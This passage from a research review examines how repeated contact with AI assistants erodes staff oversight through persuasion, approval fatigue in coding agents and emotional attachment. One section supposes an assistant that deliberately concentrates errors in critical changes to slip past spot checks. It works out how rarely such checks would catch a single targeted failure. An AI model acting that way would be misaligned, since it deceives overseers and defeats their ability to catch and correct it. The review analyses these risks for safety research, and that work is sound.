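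Staff don't return to the same claim every day, but their conversations on different subjects may still affect the same opinion. In the first experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the conversation about one theory also reduced belief in a standard list of 15 theories by about 3 points. Similarly, solving a string of unrelated bugs with the assistant might make the engineer a little more confident in its safety. If each day moved that opinion by only half a point, and the effect decayed exponentially with 40% remaining after a month, the total would approach 17 points, the same limit as for a 10-point push once a month. No experiment discussed here was designed to detect a daily effect of half a point, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

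### Learning to distrust the persuader

The calculation so far leaves out that people may learn the persuader is unreliable and so become harder to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in an online quiz, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their first experiment, 888 participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants, who earned money for persuading them.

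For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input. Their accuracy was 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 70% for those who worked alone. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

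Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point per quiz question, which would leave Claude about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Compliance with the human persuaders didn't detectably change during the quiz. In a second experiment, a DeepSeek model began about 7 points above the first experiment's human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question.

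Compliance fell significantly only when Claude argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for right answers, compliance fell by less than half a point per question, which may be chance. This difference suggests that people learned to spot bad arguments, but it doesn't show that they kept trusting good ones. Quiz takers working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time, so people who had stopped listening to Claude would still agree with it on most questions where it was right.

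Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers complied less after they had held firm, defined as being at least 80% confident in the right answer when the persuader had argued for the wrong one. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek's model. One explanation is that people who catch an AI arguing for something they know to be false discount what it tells them next.

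Learned distrust is a better explanation than the possibility that people who hold firm are better informed or more stubborn, and would have complied less on later questions anyway. If that were the reason, compliance with human persuaders should have fallen too, but it hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs replication.

Claude's style may also have contributed. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase and argument in the conversations, and the average was 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for the human persuaders. People may have started to recognise a sales pitch. If so, they could develop some resistance even when the persuader is right, because its way of arguing has become familiar. An engineer who reads the assistant's prose every day would have many chances to learn its habits.

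Even modest distrust could change these totals. Suppose that each session's effect is a tenth smaller than the last, and the other assumptions are the same as in the first version of the example. Monthly sessions then give totals of 10, 13, 13.3 and 12.6 points, so the fourth session no longer makes up for what the person has forgotten. Weekly sessions give totals of 10, 17, 22 and 25 points, which still rise, but more slowly than before.

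However, the quiz takers answered all ten questions in one sitting rather than in separate sessions, so they did not have a month in which to forget that Claude had been wrong. About half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, and a workplace assistant that was wrong that often would soon be replaced. The quiz takers also expected that their partner might mislead them, and the voters in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). By contrast, an engineer who asks an AI why a test fails has no warning that it might try to mislead or persuade them.

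More importantly, the quiz takers could recognise a wrong argument only when they already knew the answer or could work it out. An engineer can do this when the assistant discusses code she wrote, but she may not be able to when it explains a part of the system she has never seen. Learned distrust therefore protects her least against errors or deceptions she can't check, which are also the most likely to mislead her. Her trust may also grow each time the assistant turns out to be right.

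### Four weekly conversations with the same model

*Talk2AI* spread its conversations over four weeks, so in that respect it resembles staff contact more closely. Its 770 Italian volunteers each discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After every session, they rated how strong their initial arguments still were, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the model had seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

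Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, sorted the ratings into five bands and tracked how each person moved between them from week to week. Conviction was the most stable measure, and people who began in the top band, with ratings of 90 or more, rarely moved to a lower one. Ratings of reported opinion change and perceived humanness varied more, and many people's ratings of both were between 60 and 90. On all measures, most changes were small, typically about 10 points a week, and people seldom moved more than one band at a time.

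Carrillo and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations change how people see the AI, and how influenced they feel, more readily than they change people's convictions. If that is right, four weeks of contact would change the engineer's impression of the assistant before it changed her technical opinions. But the analysis is much weaker evidence that convictions are stable than it may seem.

Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had already moved them a long way, the next three ratings could stay flat and the series would not show the change. This is a serious gap, given how early beliefs moved in the single-conversation experiments. The bands can also hide gradual change. Someone whose rating fell from 88 to 81, 74 and 67 would stay in the same band for all four weeks, despite a total drop of 21 points.

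The rating of opinion change is hard to interpret because it does not show which way the opinion moved. A person could report a large change every week while her conviction stayed the same, perhaps because she found each conversation thought-provoking and then returned to her original view. She could also have moved one way in the first week and back in the second. Carrillo and colleagues treat the rating as a measure of how influenced people felt, not as a direct measure of lasting change. People can also deny influence that did occur, as the estate agents described earlier did when the listing price moved their valuations.

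The study also had no control group that answered the same questions each week without talking to a model. People asked about climate change four weeks in a row might show similar stability and similar 10-point fluctuations without AI. Writing down their views each time might even raise their ratings of conviction.

Dropout was much higher than in the retention studies. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 (29%) also passed the quality checks. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to talk to an AI, and perhaps to see it as human. Employees can't so easily stop using a tool that their job requires.

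The conversations also differed from ordinary attempts at persuasion. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject, but they had no assigned position to defend. The website also offered participants ready-made replies for challenging the model. Someone who spends ten turns defending her view may well become more attached to it, so stable convictions under these conditions don't show what a model with a goal of its own could achieve over four weeks.

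Differences between people seem to have mattered more than differences between conversations. The personal traits and conversation features that Carrillo and colleagues measured explained 21% of the variation in perceived humanness, rising to 64% when the analysis also accounted for each person's typical rating. For reported opinion change, the figures were 17% and 55%. Trust in language models was among the strongest predictors of both ratings. This fits the conspiracy results, in which trusting people also changed their beliefs more. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate an effect of the AI from the way trusting people fill in questionnaires, and it can't establish the claim in its title that only susceptible people change their minds.

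To find out whether sessions add up, researchers would need to measure opinions before the first conversation and randomise the number of persuasive sessions. One group could have four persuasive conversations about the same claim, a second group one persuasive conversation followed by three neutral ones, and a third group four neutral ones. Participants would rate the claim before and after every session, so researchers could measure how much each conversation changed opinions and how much of that change faded before the next. Everyone would rate the claim again a month after the last session. If the first group then differed from the third no more than the second group did, the extra persuasive sessions would have had no lasting effect. If it differed much more, even a small weekly effect would be a reason to worry about contact that lasts for years.

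## Trust earned at work, and how far experiments apply to trained staff

In most of the experiments so far, a persuader had a position to defend. A work assistant can also gain influence by being right, without arguing for anything. Suppose an engineer reads every line it writes in January. By March she has found three trivial mistakes in several hundred changes, and reading everything takes her an hour a day, so she reads only the changes that look difficult. By June she runs the automatic tests and reads nothing if they pass. She has a decent reason to check less at each stage. In July a change with a serious flaw passes the tests, so she doesn't read it.

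### When less checking is reasonable

Suppose a staff member takes 5 minutes to check a change made by an AI system and catches any error in it, while an error she misses takes 4 hours to repair. Five minutes is 1/48 of 4 hours, so checking saves time on average only if more than 1 change in 48 contains an error. Suppose she starts out as cautious as if she had already seen 20 changes, one of them wrong. She then estimates the error rate at 5% and checks everything. After n more changes without an error, her estimate is 1/(20 + n). It reaches 1 in 48 after 28 correct changes, perhaps a few days' work, and after that, by her estimate, checking takes more time than it saves.

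This reasoning treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose she receives 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 are critical, for example because they affect who can read customer data. The assistant makes 10 errors a month, and she checks one change in ten at random. If errors are independent of the stakes, an error occurs in a critical change only about once in ten months. Her spot checks find about one error a month, which gives her a fair idea of the error rate on critical changes too.

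If the assistant could choose when to err, it could put all 10 errors in the critical changes. This could happen, perhaps, because someone had tampered with it or because training had given it a goal of its own. The overall error rate would still be 1%, but about 9 critical errors a month would get past her, a hundred times as many as before. She would probably notice soon, because her spot checks have a 65% chance of catching at least one of the ten in the first month. But a system that erred only once, in the most important change of the year, would have a 90% chance of escaping a one-in-ten spot check. Its long record of correct work would be no evidence about that change, because the record would be the same whether or not it was going to fail there.

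She could check all ten critical changes in 50 minutes a month. That would protect her if she can tell which changes are critical and if five minutes is enough to find a deliberately hidden flaw. Errors can also cluster in important work by accident, because important tasks are often unusual and the assistant has no track record on them.

### Complacency about reliable machines

The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person left to supervise it loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and tests whether people supervising an AI coding agent notice its errors.

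The 36 participants, who could all program in Python, each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

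A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants found 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but it needs replication because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants found about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had seen a visible failure before. The quiz takers who caught an AI in a falsehood seemed to stay wary for longer, perhaps because they expected to be misled.

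The experiment took place in one sitting and had no long run of successes, so it can't show reliance growing over months. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 other regular users of AI do describe such growth. One user checked the system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they deliberately relaxed on unimportant tasks and checked more when much was at stake, which is roughly consistent with the engineer's calculation.

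### Good advice followed by bad

An experiment on computer security came closer to the engineer's situation, because the system's advice was good at first and then became bad. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to imagine that they had a new job and had to set up a laptop for working from home. The five tasks covered the password, firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock. The supposed employer had provided a chatbot for security questions, and participants had no internet access to check its advice.

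For the first three tasks, the chatbot used a model the researchers had adjusted to give sound advice. They then secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so each topic came up in the bad-advice phase for some participants.

Lit and colleagues report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, and that participants used the incorrect advice to complete 16 of the 30 tasks in the bad phase. These counts are slightly inconsistent, since eight people with two tasks each already account for all 16. Perhaps some of the others followed the advice without finishing the task. Participants followed between about half and two-thirds of the bad advice.

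Participants often followed the chatbot's advice despite doubting it. The researchers classified participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases while its advice was good, but in only 11 of 28 once it was bad. One participant, who would not trust a chatbot to set up an ordinary person's computer securely, still opened two firewall ports on its advice. People who knew little about firewalls had no other basis for deciding. Trust ratings alone would not have shown how often people complied.

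The chatbot also seemed to earn trust for accuracy that had no bearing on whether its security advice was sound. Both versions usually gave correct directions to the relevant Windows menus, which participants could confirm within seconds. One person's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 after the chatbot recommended disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were right. Similarly, an engineer who gets a command and a security design together from an assistant can see immediately that the command runs, and may trust the design more as a result.

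However, the experiment doesn't show that the good advice made people follow the bad advice, because it had no comparison group that received bad advice from the first task onward. Participants might have followed the bad advice just as often without the good phase, and Lit and colleagues think that some judged each piece of advice separately. To measure the effect of a good record, researchers could randomly assign people to receive one, five or twenty sound answers before the first bad one.

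### How approval habits change with experience

Records from coding agents cover much longer periods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

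This looks like reliance growing with exposure, but selection may explain some of it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Other users may have taken a while to find the setting.

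Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a less reassuring explanation is that users who have turned approval off can no longer refuse a bad action and can only interrupt. Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

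Anthropic's own employees are more like the staff in question. From August to December, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have been right to intervene less, because the tool had improved. Anthropic would have to count the errors employees missed to find out whether they relaxed too much.

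Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, not Anthropic employees, who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

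This is the most direct evidence here that people check less as they see more requests within a single session. It needs some caution, because Anthropic published it to promote an automatic replacement for human approval, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been those who clicked through requests fastest, and who would have approved it earlier too.

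The same announcement reports that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Nearly all the commands may be safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do scrutinise some of its proposals. A plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, and the user usually has an opinion about it, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code.

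An approval request can leave out much of what it authorises. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. Its analysis of 290 reports identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request hadn't given enough information for a sensible decision. Some users turn approval off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

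Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password, so a reviewer who reads every line may still miss it.

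### How staff differ from survey participants

Most of the persuasion experiments in the earlier sections recruited members of the public, who had little at stake and often little knowledge of the topic. Staff know more, have firmer views and answer for their decisions. All three differences should make them somewhat harder to persuade, but the evidence for each is mixed.

Of the factors that might help people catch an AI's errors, expertise in the subject has the clearest support, and it seems to help more than experience with the tool. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners found 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the security experiment, participants resisted the bad advice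 mainly when it conflicted with something they already knew.

But experts also delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how well users understood their task. One instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Suppose that 1% of actions contain a silent defect. Over 100 instructions, the novice's agent would make about 5 defects, and the novice would miss 4 of them at the beginners' detection rate. The expert's agent would make 12, and the expert would miss 5 at the advanced programmers' rate. This is only an illustration, because the two studies measure expertise differently and experts' clearer instructions probably lead to fewer defects per action. But it shows how a better reviewer could let through as many errors as a worse one.

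Professional skill didn't protect the estate agents or the most skilled mammogram readers described earlier. Both results come from brief studies outside AI companies, but they are still a reason not to assume that staff are immune in their own field.

Firm prior views should make persuasion harder. The conspiracy experiments suggest this, and Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, expect strong views to take longer to shift. But an engineer may have firm views about whether AI systems are dangerous in general and none about whether a particular log entry is harmless. Her initial view on that question may be no firmer than a survey participant's view of an unfamiliar policy. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about how effective AI persuasion of laboratory staff would be.

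Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI when they were responsible for the outcome. But an engineer is usually also responsible for finishing on time. If her manager sees every missed deadline and almost none of the flaws she prevents, accountability may lead her to check less.

Awareness of the risk seems to offer little protection. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, not because knowing about incidents makes people careless. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a general warning is enough, and neither does the fact that programmers missed silent defects after a warning about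 the limits of the checks.

Showing people their own mistakes may work better. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Their detection of silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also explain the improvement.

Other features of the job, such as the amount of material, probably make staff more vulnerable than the public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. People under time pressure take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes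 its tests. The silent defects were the kind of error that this second shortcut misses.

Staff also face questions that no one can check alone. A participant in the security experiment could have used ordinary knowledge to reject the bad password advice. But an engineer who asks why a model behaved oddly during training may need days to test the answer, and the colleague who could confirm it may be relying on the same assistant. That engineer is in much the same position as the participants who followed firewall advice they doubted.

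Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's report on expertise, and someone whose work depends on it can't easily stop using it.

The findings on reliance apply to staff more directly than those on persuasion, because many of the people in the reliance studies were developers doing similar work with similar tools. They seem to check the output less as they use the tools more. It is reasonable to expect an engineer who knows the subject well to be persuaded less than the public, but the experiments give no good reason to expect this when she can't check the answer.

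The engineer may also lose expertise. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. Bainbridge described this loss of practice. If it happens to the engineer, she would trust the assistant more after six months of daily use and be less able to tell when that trust is misplaced.

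## Emotional attachment to an AI system

After six months, the engineer may also be fond of the assistant. This needn't affect her work, since people often report the mistakes of colleagues they're fond of. But if her fondness made her slower to restrict the assistant, repeated contact could bias her judgement even if the assistant never argued for anything.

*The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of work by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas, lists four markers psychologists look for in attachment: closeness, comfort under stress, distress at separation, and security, meaning that the person draws enough confidence from the bond to get on with life. De Freitas argues that users of companion systems show all four. Some of his evidence is limited, such as a study of 14 users of the companion app Replika, who had made it part of their lunch breaks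 or bedtimes. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant, which is closer to what staff use, ranked it below their human relationships.

Repeated contact could produce such a bond in several ways, one of which is disclosure. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that people become close by telling each other increasingly personal things. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants revealed more about themselves from one session to the next and felt closer to the model. This doesn't show that disclosure caused the closeness, and the study had no comparison group that went without a model.

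Warm and agreeable replies may also encourage attachment. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with a sycophantic model, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Participants were also less satisfied with their real social contacts. When they could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

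Constant availability and habit probably matter too, though there is less direct evidence for them. If the engineer gets stuck at eleven at night, she can get an answer from the assistant but not from her colleagues. Each time it helps, she has more reason to open it again, and after some months she may do so without thinking.

De Freitas adds that people can become attached by giving care as well as receiving it. Some companion apps seem to need their users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested a reply to a departing user that began "I exist solely for you, remember?" Companies have little reason to make a work assistant do this, but almost any chatbot can write about its own feelings if someone asks.

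### A trial that varied a model's warmth

The most informative experimental study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

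The researchers wanted to adjust the model's warmth by degrees, much as a drug trial compares doses. By warmth they meant humour, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one formal, and used them to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. If h stands for the numbers at one layer of the model and v for the vector, the model continues with

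h′ = h + λv.

Adding v makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) unchanged. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it. When simulated users asked models to change their manner partway through a conversation, those that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

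The vector also made the model more sycophantic, with scores on a sycophancy test rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The "warm" model was therefore also more inclined to agree, and the trials can't separate people's responses to its warmth from their responses to its agreement.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK politics) and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on attachment. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

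| Rating, 0–100 | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points | The warm models' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, possibly chance | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warm models |

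Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found a machine's claims of personal experience off-putting. The researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level with the largest effect.

### Liking and wanting

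Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the urge to return to it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps checking a phone they no longer enjoy.

Over the month, people found warm models slightly less engaging with each session and cold models slightly more engaging. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased. People who had used warm models ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

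Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is one more in every 11 when a warm model that discusses emotional topics is compared with a cold model that discusses politics.

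The 23% doesn't establish a rate of addiction, because participants were sorted only by the direction of change, so a very small fall in liking counted the same as a large one. Sadness also increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. This may be a sign of attachment, since distress at separation is one of its markers, but it doesn't show a bond growing steadily. Participants were also losing paid work, which may also explain some of the sadness. It can't explain why sadness rose faster with warm models, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant.

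At the end of the main trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model instead of finishing immediately. The odds were twice as high as in another trial, where people had talked to the model only once, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. Some of this is politeness, but politeness alone wouldn't explain the difference. People weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so the difference may not be due to the extra contact. Warm models didn't receive more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because the coldest model also received many.

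Attachment brought no clear benefit. Warm models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month. The margin of error for emotional health rules out effects larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

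For staff, the topic of conversation may matter more than the model's warmth. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points over political ones, and the gap widened during the month, while warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Reliance here combined wanting to bring problems to the model with having used its information or acted on its advice, so part of the topic effect may arise because a debate about tax policy rarely gives anyone advice to act on. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who uses the assistant only for code is less likely to become attached than one who also tells it about her family.

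Total contact in this trial was only about 100 to 200 minutes. At two hours a day, the engineer reaches that within two working days. Her attachment might be far stronger after six months, or it might have levelled off in the first few weeks.

### Where other studies agree and disagree

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and participants sent over 300,000 messages. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

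People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These are only correlations, because people chose how long to use it, from an average of 1 minute a day to 28. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are lonely.

The first version of the paper also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because voice itself made people talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been more dependent for other reasons. A later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

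In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that in everyday use, where people choose between voice and text, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations. Yet random assignment to voice did not make people more dependent. The likely reason is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, so comparisons based on everyday use can mislead about the effects of voice.

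Phang and colleagues used software to classify over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In the survey, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Participation was voluntary, so respondents may have had stronger feelings about ChatGPT than most users.

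In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more, but this too is a correlation.

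These experiments give little evidence that a few weeks of moderate use does the average person much harm. Their results differ more on personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, while the first version of the MIT and OpenAI study linked personal topics to lower dependence. The comparison groups may explain this difference, since those in the MIT and OpenAI study could choose any topic, including their own troubles, while those in the study by Kirk and colleagues were assigned to debate UK policy.

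None of these studies shows that more contact causes more attachment. Fang and colleagues let participants choose how much to talk, and Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between their single-session and four-week trials. Guingrich and Graziano did randomise contact, but their control group played word games and so had no chatbot to become attached to. The evidence that warmth causes attachment is much stronger.

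### Whether attachment makes people comply

An attached reviewer might excuse an assistant's odd behaviour, hesitate to report it or put off a decision to shut it down. However, the experiments don't establish that a stronger bond gives a system more influence.

One experiment suggests that an AI's arguments are little more persuasive when it seems human. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants talked to a model that used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers randomised whether they described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell in every group, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference. This fits the earlier finding that removing evidence from a dialogue made it much less effective,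 even though people's sense of rapport hardly changed.

However, the experiment tests only whether people more readily believe a stranger who seems human in a single conversation. Participants who thought they were talking to a human expert had no history with that person and nothing to lose by disagreeing, so the results don't show whether people would do a favour for something they had grown fond of over six months.

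A little acquaintance with AI agents may increase their influence on people's attitudes. In the experiment by Sasaki and Inaba, attitudes changed most when an icebreaker session came first and the second AI agent was then persuaded. But the session was only a brief introduction, and it may have worked by making the second agent's agreement more convincing.

Evidence about beliefs may also be a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that most increased behaviour such as signing petitions. How much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in attitudes (0.87), but in a second study it had no clear relationship with the change in behaviour. If facts matter less for actions, something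 else must matter more, possibly a personal bond. So the conspiracy experiment can't rule out that attachment affects what staff approve, even if it doesn't change their beliefs.

People can also like an adviser without following its advice, at least when the adviser isn't asking for anything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither kind of advice changed incentivised behaviour. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. The AI had instructions to discuss the decision, but not to push for a larger donation, so participants had little pressure to resist.

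Akbulut and colleagues come closer to measuring both. Over their five days, closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points a session from a middling level, and participants' stated willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points. But they also rated the model as increasingly competent, which would be reason enough to take more advice. After the first session, people whose model was instructed to personalise its replies felt just as close to it as the control group did but were less willing to take its advice, so something other than closeness caused that difference.

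Records of real use show a correlation between attachment and influence, though not that one causes the other. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or done something they regretted, such as sending a message the AI had written and later saying that it didn't sound like them. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of such harm, these signs were more common when the user seemed more attached. Of four risk factors, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations with these signs.

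A person in distress may become attached to a chatbot and also make decisions she regrets, without one causing the other. The same AI model rated attachment and harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both. The potential for harm was also concentrated in topics unrelated to most staff's work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

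No published trial seems to have tested whether people comply more with an AI system because they are attached to it. Kirk and colleagues may have the data to test this. In weekly tasks, their participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to stay in the study. The researchers have reserved those results for a separate paper.

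Even those results may not fully separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the model's manner, since a warm model might raise donations by asking nicely. A study could separate them better by giving everyone the same request, with the same reasons, after a month of contact with a model. Half would receive it from the model they knew and half from an unfamiliar model with the same manner. Any extra compliance with the familiar model would come from the shared history, though some of it could be due to trust in the model's competence rather than affection.

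### Two cases of people acting for a system

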